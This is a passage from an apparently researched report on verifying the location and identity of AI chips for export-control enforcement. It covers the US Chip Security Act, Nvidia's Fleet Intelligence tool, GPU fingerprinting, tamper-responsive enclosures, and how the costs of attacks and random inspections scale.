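According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a system could reach this accuracy only with a landmark server close to the chip and very little unexplained delay. It could then tell which city a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres.

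Coverage is therefore a practical problem. Brass and Aarne say that placing landmark servers is far from trivial, and they leave the details open. They expect operators would have to revise the system as the world's networks change. A new undersea cable can shorten a route, and a broken one can lengthen it, without any chip moving.

They also see value in results that don't give a location. Regulators could look into a chip that has never reported, one that has stopped reporting, or one whose usual delay suddenly changes. Each of these can have an innocent cause. If maintenance or rerouted traffic made one in a thousand of 100,000 GPUs fail a weekly check, investigators would face 100 false alarms a week. This is one reason to describe the benefit, as CSET does, as generating leads and imposing costs on smugglers. A smuggler can always disconnect a chip from the network, and the system then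 records only that the chip has stopped reporting.

Brass and Aarne expect timed checks to dissuade most adversaries from trying to fake a chip's location, but they think technologically advanced ones could manipulate the method. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report is based on an August 2024 workshop, want chips to withstand physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, and they treat this as an open research problem. They also want to prevent location checks from leaking an owner's trade secrets or becoming a means of surveillance.

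These differences matter because the assessments concern different uses of location reports. Investigators can tolerate an occasional false lead. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a more ambitious bargain, in which reliable location reports would let companies sell chips to countries that might otherwise face export controls. They think governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, and find it more plausible that location reports would keep the controls from spreading to more countries. A forged signature would do much more harm under this bargain than in an investigation, because the sale would have depended on the signature being genuine.

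CSET's recommendations address a non-cryptographic weakness. After a chip has been resold several times, it may be unclear who should report it missing. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to check that it is there. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET also recommends that the landmark servers belong to an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest.

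Critics doubt that location is worth knowing. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a GPU in a Singapore server might be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection is weaker against occasional pings than against continuous tracking. The second is correct that a ping can't reveal who is using a chip over the internet, so regulators who care about remote use need other rules for it. But location still matters, because moving a chip from Singapore to China without a licence breaks the rules whatever the chip is used for.

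### The Chip Security Act

The US bill that would require such checks has become more flexible as it has moved through Congress. A version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in August 2025 would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. In June 2026, Representative Huizenga (2026) offered a longer text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House defence bill. It defines a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that timed pings are only one of the options.

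| Option | What it involves | Does it rely on a secret in the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Periodic on-site checks or inventories at the approved destination | No |
| Company attestations | Periodic confirmation by a US-headquartered or other reliable entity that all its chips are accounted for | No |
| Ping-based location verification | Timed exchanges with a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware | Yes |
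| Other mechanisms | Anything that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | It depends on the mechanism |

The attestations in the second row are a company's statements about its stock, not signatures produced by a chip. Commerce would choose among the options and could vary the requirements by region and company. If it chose audits everywhere, the learning attacks on chip secrets would matter little to the Act, although inspectors would still need a way to tell GPUs apart.

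In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that a company with notice of a visit can move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this point doesn't depend on it. Pings are only modestly accurate, but they have the advantage that a landmark server can send one at any hour without warning.

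The June text of the Act also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. A smuggled chip could therefore keep working after someone noticed it was missing, and the penalties would fall on people and companies. The identity check would have to use whatever keys the chips already have. The requirements exclude chips inside the United States, CPUs, and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and existing export-control powers had not dealt with foreign rivals, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

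The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. Commerce would have 210 days to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalize them. If the president signed the Act at the end of 2026, the requirement would take effect by the end of 2027. Rehman notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days.

Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce would also have to study whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile. Under the June text, the study would include an estimate of the cost of tampering with or circumventing each method "at-scale". This is the right thing to estimate, because an attack that takes a specialist laboratory a month per chip threatens a location system much less than one that can be repeated on the next thousand chips for almost nothing. Commerce could then require the stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing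 its assessment, which by Rehman's count might be about four years after the Act passes.

### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

The Act was not yet law, but it had a nearly clear path to passage as part of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and negotiators from both chambers then discussed which chip measures to attach to the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a very good chance of becoming law.

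On 3 December Politico reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, and called this "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills in the defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a bill restricting chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which location checks can't detect.

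Faisal reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the leaders would release the defence package within days. Until they do, the June amendment is a guide to the Act's contents, but the final wording may differ. Faisal describes the version under negotiation as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice between pings and other methods.

### Whether it can be done

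The chip industry has questioned whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements untested and warned against rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features", which it said could undermine trust in American chips. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, the news report that quotes the association, also describes a letter supporting the bill from companies including GeoComply.

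Representative Bill Foster gave his account of Nvidia's private view in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarises. He was working with Nvidia's representatives on the technical questions and recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. This is one side's memory of a conversation, and Foster cosponsors the bill. But it fits with what Nvidia has done since and with Dorsey's statement that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia H100s.

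Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed considerably. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying on an earlier trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

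Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign AI cloud companies. The tool is free, and Nvidia presents it as a way to help with "possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes it as verifying both the identity and the location of GPUs, so it has to support the same two claims as a timed reply.

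EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking tool combines communication delays with telemetry, the readings that servers send about themselves. The delays cannot fall below a physical minimum. But the telemetry comes from machines that the cloud company controls, so if the company is dishonest, the readings are only as reliable as the software and keys that protect them.

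Fleet Intelligence partly addresses the association's doubts about feasibility because it is already in use on more than 100,000 GPUs, although O'Gara and colleagues note that a frontier developer may use that many for a single model. This coverage does not show how well the tool would work against an owner who tried to deceive it, and Nvidia has published no test of that. Nvidia also had not given a start date for the new requirement when Voltgrid News reported the announcement.

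CSET's advice on conflicts of interest applies here too. Nvidia sells the GPUs, certifies their keys and supplies the software that checks where they are, and a missing GPU could embarrass the company. CSET would accept a chip designer being responsible for reporting missing chips, but it wants someone else to run the landmark servers.

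## Recognising a GPU by its physical variation and sealing it against tampering

To act on a location check, a regulator needs a record of which chips exist and where each one should be. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of AI chips. Auditors could then work out who was responsible for a missing chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in under a year, and Ansari calls registries a near-term option. Few factories would have to take part, because fewer than two dozen made chips with features below 14 nanometres as of 2023. It would be very hard to build another factory to make untraced "ghost chips" that came anywhere near the state of the art.

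Chips already in use are a bigger gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry works especially well against training runs spread over many sites, because such runs need more hardware than a single cluster would. But newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to registered ones and cross a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge.

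### Why a serial number is not enough

Each registry entry must also match one physical chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a unique digital ID, or an identifier that the factory physically adds to the chip. If the identifier is only a number, anyone who can read it can copy it onto something else.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The defendants allegedly sent many of them on to China and filled the company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker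 allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas and their boxes. No court has yet tested these allegations.

A replica that doesn't work can't sign anything, so an inspector who switched the servers on and asked for a signature would have exposed the dummies. A private key is therefore a much better link between a chip and its registry entry than a sticker, as long as nobody copies the key. Manufacturing variation is attractive to a regulator worried about copying because an owner can't move it to another chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions PUFs as a "preliminary idea" for identifying chips, and Ansari cites a similar suggestion along with a warning that its security and feasibility need more research.

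Neither suggestion specifies a strong or a weak PUF, though only a strong one would give an owner responses to train a model on.

### Telling identical GPUs apart

Manufacturing variation makes a GPU's ordinary circuits differ from chip to chip. Software can measure these differences to identify an individual GPU, without a purpose-built PUF. This measurement is called a GPU fingerprint.

The technique began as a threat to privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could distinguish computers with identical hardware and software. A GPU contains many execution units that work in parallel. The page makes the GPU draw several points, with a long calculation for one point and trivial calculations for the others, and times the whole drawing. The time depends mainly on the unit that received the long calculation. By moving this calculation from point to point,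 the page builds a list of times that reflects the speed of the individual units. Laor and colleagues compare the method to an arbiter PUF.

They trained a classifier on traces from each group of identical devices and tested it on new traces. The table gives some of their results with the timing method that worked best for each group.

| Devices | Number | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the classifier |
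|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 10% | 93.0% |
| PCs with Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 63.7% |
| PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10% | 95.8% |
| Apple Mac minis with M1 chips | 4 | 25% | 73.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 phones | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% |

To check that the classifier was recognising the silicon, the team swapped the hard drives of two PCs, which did not change its results. When they swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, the classifier identified each PC as the one its processor came from. Over 24 days of tests on 21 PCs, accuracy stayed above chance but fell slightly in one of the two browsers.

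Later methods make parts of the GPU compete with each other instead of timing them. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren) made threads, which are small tasks running in parallel, compete for a lock that only one could hold at a time, and recorded the order in which they obtained it. On six PCs and four phones, this was up to 310 times faster than DrawnApart and up to 1.8 times more accurate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) used a related method to re-identify a device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for guessing. That is accurate enough to be a serious problem for someone who wants to browse anonymously, but a regulator using the same tool would get three identifications in ten wrong.

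Software that runs directly on a GPU can measure much more than a web page can. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each of a data-centre GPU's 142 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, took to fetch data from a shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But the times for individual blocks typically differed by about 12 cycles between the two GPUs, while repeated measurements of one block differed by less than a hundredth of a cycle. A classifier distinguished the GPUs every time, and an hour at full load left the pattern unchanged. Two GPUs are far too few to show that every L40 has its own pattern, but they show that the differences can be large compared with the measurement noise.

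### A new fingerprint for every check

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using fingerprints instead of keys when a landmark server checks a chip's location, because an owner might extract the key and leave a decoy to respond in the chip's place.

Tee and Happel make the fingerprint depend on a seed, a number that the server chooses. If the fingerprint were fixed, the owner could record it once and send the recording from then on.

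1. Before a GPU is sold, a trusted party runs the fingerprinting program on it with many random seeds and records the results. This is the registration phase.
2. After the sale, a landmark server sends the GPU a seed that it has not used before and starts a clock.
3. The GPU runs the program with that seed and returns the new fingerprint.
4. The server compares the fingerprint with the registered ones for the same seed, and checks that the reply came quickly enough.

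The program builds on the method of Hohentanner and colleagues. In each round, one thread from every streaming multiprocessor tries to add 1 to a shared counter. The value a thread reads from the counter gives its place in the order, which differs from GPU to GPU. The seed determines which thread takes part in each multiprocessor and how long it waits before trying. The places from many rounds make up the fingerprint.

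The server compares two fingerprints $a$ and $b$ by adding up the differences between their entries:

$$D(a,b) = \sum_i |a_i - b_i|.$$

Suppose GPU A registered the fingerprint (3, 1, 4, 2) and GPU B registered (1, 4, 2, 3). A reply of (3, 2, 4, 1) is at a distance of 2 from A's fingerprint and 8 from B's, so the server attributes it to A. This matching needs no machine learning, whereas the browser studies trained classifiers.

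Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as registered fingerprints and the other two as later replies, then repeated this with different divisions of the runs. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. Most of the variation between runs was small, but a GPU occasionally gave a fingerprint quite unlike its usual one. When the server could use the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

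These are strong results for a first test, but 24 GPUs make only 276 pairs that the server could confuse, whereas a fleet of 100,000 makes about five billion. The experiment was also easier than a regulator's task, because the server only had to choose the closest match, which always produces an answer, even if the reply comes from an unregistered GPU. A regulator needs a maximum distance beyond which the server rejects a reply, and needs to know how often that limit would reject genuine GPUs and accept others. Tee and Happel don't give those error rates, but they say the method needs tests with more GPUs and seeds, at different temperatures, after transport and power cycles, and over a GPU's whole life.

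Registration would also take time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs per seed take about 23 seconds. Daily checks over a three-year working life would use 1,095 seeds and require about seven hours of registration per GPU, while weekly checks would require about one hour. After the sale, the regulator could add seeds only by running them on a GPU whose identity it had established in some other way.

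### What the security of the fingerprint depends on

Tee and Happel's central condition is that nobody without live access to the chip can produce the right fingerprint in the time allowed, including by simulating the chip or predicting its response. If the seed is the challenge and the fingerprint is the response, this is the condition for a secure strong PUF with a time limit added.

The experiment did not test this condition. It measured uniqueness, meaning whether the fingerprints of different GPUs differ, and reliability, meaning whether each GPU repeats its own. In a further test of 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. An owner therefore can't answer a new seed by resending an old reply, but might still work out the new reply from many old ones. The earlier strong PUFs showed that a design can score well on uniqueness and reliability and still be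 easy to model.

The history of those PUFs is a reason for caution. Researchers who studied them closely repeatedly overturned claims that a design was hard to model, and a GPU's owner has unlimited access to the GPU's responses.

We can't infer from that history how hard a GPU would be to model. The best-known attacks began with a short formula for an arbiter PUF, and nobody has published an equivalent for races between GPU threads. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error because the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary. So there is no estimate of how many responses a model would need, or of whether any practical number would be enough. It is also unclear whether success against one GPU would make the next one easier to imitate, which matters a great deal to a regulator responsible for thousands. The lack of a formula also leaves the designers without an argument for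 why prediction should be hard, so it isn't evidence of security.

The time limit would rule out a slow simulation, but it is loose because the genuine GPU takes 2.9 seconds to reply.

Tee and Happel recommend repeated attempts to break the scheme, preferably with help from people who know how the GPUs work. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated all the known ones would still fear an unfamiliar one. The server needs registered results for comparison, so someone would have to run the reserve programs on every GPU before sale and then keep those programs secret for years.

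### Why a slow fingerprint blurs the location

An ordinary signature takes very little time, so most of the delay in a timed reply comes from the network. A fingerprint reverses this, and the server has to subtract the computing time before it can calculate a distance. If the whole exchange takes $T$, the GPU needs at least $C$ to compute the fingerprint and signals travel at speed $v$, then the distance satisfies

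$$d \le \frac{v\,(T-C)}{2}.$$

Any uncertainty in $C$ becomes uncertainty about the location. If the running time varies by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, a signal in fibre could cover 5,800 km in that time, or 2,900 km in each direction. The server then couldn't tell a slightly slow run in Kuala Lumpur from a normal run on the Chinese island of Hainan. Even a 0.1% variation would mean an uncertainty of 290 km. Tee and Happel raise the problem but don't report how much the running time varied in their tests.

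The server can't use one standard time for all GPUs of a model, so the registration phase would have to record each GPU's own running time. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) found that the performance of nominally identical GPUs in five large computing centres varied by 8% on average. Those measurements covered whole applications and may not carry over to a short fingerprinting program. If its running time also varied by 8%, the difference would be 232 milliseconds, which corresponds to 23,200 km, more than the distance to the opposite side of the Earth.

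Random variation in timing is easier to handle, because the server can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply. Tee and Happel point out that repetition doesn't help if the owner can make the program run faster than it did at registration, for example by overclocking the GPU or improving the code. The owner could then move the chip farther away and still reply on time. The regulator would need a reliable figure for the fastest possible running time, which is harder to establish than the usual one.

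A shorter program would reduce both problems. In Laor and Oren's tests on Galaxy S23 phones, DrawnApart took about 16 seconds per trace, while their own method was 310 times as fast, taking about 50 milliseconds. A 1% variation in 50 milliseconds corresponds to only 50 km. The tests used four phones and a different program, so the 50-millisecond result shows only that fingerprinting can be much faster.

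Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, avoid the computing time by measuring location separately. They fingerprint a GPU by its memory delays, which barely changed on one RTX 5090 during six hours at full load. To locate a GPU, they had measuring stations around the world contact its host server. For a rented B200, measurements from 168 stations placed the server within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

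This is much more precise than a 2.9-second fingerprint allows, but the stations timed replies from an open port on the host machine, and the GPU played no part in them. The certificate contains both sets of measurements and a hash that would reveal later changes, but it doesn't show that the fingerprinted GPU was in the machine that answered. The memory pattern is also fixed, with no seed to vary it, so an owner could send an old recording. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method isn't tamper-proof and present it as a check on cooperative hosts. It is better suited to a customer checking whether a cloud company has supplied the right GPU than to a regulator who suspects the company of smuggling.

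### Seals that show tampering and enclosures that react to it

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the GPU, and wouldn't necessarily show that the owner had attached a probe to the board or replaced the circuit that counts the GPU's operations. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that today's commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor usage, and that someone who controls the host machine can reset or forge a GPU's counters.

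A family of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a physical barrier around the whole system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor (the monitoring chip described earlier). Besides metering, this processor could sign statements about the AI chip's work and take part in location checks.

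A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think tamper evidence is enough for checking claims about past use, because an owner who opened many enclosures would probably be found out. It isn't enough for promises about future use, because an owner who no longer cared about discovery could break the seals and carry on computing. To enforce those promises, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can get round the guarantee.

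Tamper evidence is the simpler of the two, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. Some Cold War seals were breakable, but it would be difficult to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. The method depends on inspectors being able to visit and examine the seals.

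A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a thin conductor winding back and forth through its walls. Sensors continuously measure the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the enclosure can erase its keys or permanently disable the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into the chip's circuits. Designers could add capacitors to existing products, but embedding thousands of one-way electrical switches in the chip to disable it would require a new chip design. A false alarm could destroy a very expensive GPU, so the sensors have to be reliable as well as sensitive.

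### Making the key from the enclosure wall

Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure PUF as combining the two approaches. The enclosure's wall contains a conductive mesh whose electrical properties vary from one enclosure to the next. Circuits inside measure the mesh and derive a secret key from the measurements, much as a chip derives a key from the start-up pattern of its SRAM. If somebody damages the wall, the measurements change and the circuits can no longer rebuild the key. The chip then can't sign attestations or decrypt data the key protected.

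The main advantage is that the protection works without a battery, even if someone opens the enclosure while the power is off, because the key depends on the wall being intact. The circuits still have to correct ordinary noise, so a designer must make them tolerate the changes that heat and age cause in the mesh but not the change caused by a small hole.

The first limit is speed, because rebuilding the key may take seconds while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A device that has already loaded its key might not detect the damage in time, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors, which again require a battery.

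The key is also exposed while the chip uses it, because the rebuilt key travels along wires and sits in registers, where an attacker with fine probes or a laser might read it. One possible defence is to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF. Another is a PUF that can generate many keys, so that the device doesn't have to read out the same secret repeatedly. That works less well for stored data, which the device has to decrypt with the same key every time.

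Losing the key stops the AI chip from computing only if the key protects something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, because one leaked copy of the firmware could make all of the adversary's chips usable again.

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which also has to pass through or around the barrier. A layer between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to get in and out. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

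A larger enclosure around a whole tray or rack of GPUs would be quicker to design, because it wouldn't have to fit each chip closely. But one breach would expose many GPUs, and technicians couldn't replace a faulty one without opening the enclosure. Manufacturers could include spare GPUs to take over from faulty ones, which is easier in some network layouts than in others.

It is uncertain how well any of this would withstand a government. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can resist even highly motivated states. In the companion report on technical options, Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, though they can't say how much defeating each additional device would cost. When they wrote, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them,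 but they are cryptographic devices that produce far less heat than an AI chip. Ansari classifies FlexHEG as needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a fully integrated design would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins work. Adding enclosures to existing hardware would be faster.

### Where modelling attacks would matter

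An enclosure PUF, like a weak PUF inside a chip, gives a modelling attack no data to train on. This holds even if the PUF can generate many keys, as long as the device never reveals the keys or the measurements used to derive them.

Tee and Happel's GPU, by contrast, sends its raw response to the server at every check, and its owner can produce as many more responses as they like. Modelling is therefore the main untested threat to their scheme. If a regulator used the fingerprint alongside a signing key, an impostor would need both a copy of the key and a working model of that GPU.

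## How much security each governance use needs

How well a chip has to protect its secrets depends on who owns it and what the owner would gain by cheating. The 2024 CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, distinguishes three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial context, owners spend little on attacks and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered.

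Reporting to a domestic regulator comes closest to the minimally adversarial context. If a developer lies to its own government about how much computing it used, its employees may talk and a court can punish it. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless treat domestic developers as covert adversaries, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. They still expect a cheating company to limit the secret to a few people, and any physical tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost.

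Smuggling is covertly adversarial. Defendants in the 2026 case allegedly staged thousands of replica servers, an expense that makes sense only for people who want to avoid discovery. A buyer in China has less reason to fear discovery, because American investigators can't visit. But a check meant only to find missing chips doesn't need the buyer's cooperation, since a chip that stops responding already gives investigators a lead.

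A treaty between rival states can move from a covertly adversarial context to an openly adversarial one. While a state claims to comply, it is a covert adversary, but Petrie and Aarne think it could still assign hundreds of specialists to an attack. If it openly breaks the treaty, it might assign thousands. Checking what a state has done therefore needs a different level of protection from guaranteeing what it will do.

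### The cost of each further chip

Security researchers usually report whether they broke a device. A regulator also needs to know how much it costs to break the next one. If preparing an attack costs $F$ and each chip then costs $c$, an attack on $n$ chips costs

$$C(n) = F + cn.$$

Suppose preparing an attack costs $10 million and the owner wants to cheat with 10,000 chips. If breaking each chip costs another $10, the total is $10.1 million. If it costs another $50,000, the total is $510 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the cost of breaking each additional chip may matter more than the first successful break.

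The number of chips a cheater needs depends on their aim. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model from protected hardware, so the cost of the first break matters most. Secretly training a large model takes thousands of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a system of chip inspections, calculates that a training run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year, even if they ran at full speed.

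A leaked shared secret is the cheapest attack to repeat. Once a licence provider's private key leaks, for example, $c$ is close to zero.

A modelling attack on a strong PUF has to be repeated for each device, because each has its own delays, but this gives little protection if a script can run the attacks. For the seven-chain XOR PUF described earlier, collecting the CRPs at the speed of Becker's radio tag and training the general neural network would take up to 28 minutes per device. At that rate, attacking 10,000 devices would take roughly 4,700 hours, or two days with 100 attacks running in parallel.

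Laboratory work on each package is much harder to repeat. If altering one chip occupied a laboratory for a week, altering 10,000 would take 192 years of laboratory time. The week is an assumption, because no published work gives the time or price of altering a current AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say that the feasibility of such a programme depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each attempt takes, but they give no figures.

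No published experiment on an AI accelerator establishes how much work a learned side-channel attack would take for each additional chip. The network that Bursztein and colleagues trained on one microcontroller also worked on another. If an owner could take the measurements without opening an accelerator's package, each additional chip might take minutes. But if every chip needed careful preparation or new training, the cost would approach that of laboratory work.

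| Attack | Work done once | Work on each further device | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a secret that many chips trust | Obtaining the secret | Almost none | Hypothetical for AI chips |
| Learning a logic-locking key | Obtaining the netlist and training a model | Almost none if all chips of the design share the key | Old test circuits |
| Modelling a strong PUF | Developing the attack | Collecting CRPs and training, often minutes | Radio tags, FPGAs, simulations |
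| Forging CPU attestations, without machine learning | Equipment costing under $1,000 | About 45 minutes for WireTap | Intel server processors |
| Learned side-channel attack on a signing key | Collecting labelled traces and training | Unknown for accelerators | Microcontrollers |
| Imitating a GPU fingerprint | Unknown | Unknown | Untested |
| Physically reading or copying an SRAM PUF | Equipping a laboratory | Laboratory work, with no published price | Older microcontrollers |

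The cheap learning attacks in this table are on targets that AI accelerators are not known to use for attestation. The cost per chip of attacking the keys that accelerators do use is unknown, and a regulator can't treat that as evidence that the cost is high.

### What a random inspection can find

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and that full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for visits.

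The reason is that inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If an owner has altered a share $f$ of a large fleet, and an inspector recognises an altered chip with probability $q$, then inspecting $n$ random chips finds at least one with probability

$$P = 1-(1-fq)^n.$$

The table shows the probability of finding at least one altered chip when inspectors check 300 chips. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips and inspectors always recognise an alteration, that probability is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

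| Share of fleet altered | Inspectors recognise every altered chip | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 70% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

An owner with 100,000 H100s would need about 4% of them for the year-long training run described above. If the run required altering those chips, inspecting a sample of 300 would very probably expose it. Repeated inspections help detect smaller schemes. If 0.1% of the fleet stayed altered, inspecting 300 chips every month would have a 97% chance of finding at least one altered chip within a year. Sampling is nearly useless against an owner who needs to alter only a handful of chips. If 10 of the 100,000 were altered, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one.

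The number of inspectors needed is plausible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The calculation assumes that chips log traces of the models they train and that inspectors can detect any tampering with the logs.

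Owners could also send their chips to the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the US government pick chips at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy or similar office. It cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American computing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so sending in 300 more for inspection would be a modest burden.

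All of this depends on a complete list of chips and a truly random choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore calls for a registry, and suggests that chips record when they were switched off so that owners have to explain the gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice, so that owners have little time for a cover-up, and video surveillance of data centres and storage sites. In the replica-server case, prosecutors say that cameras filmed a defendant and an accomplice moving the serial-number stickers (Fortune, 2026).

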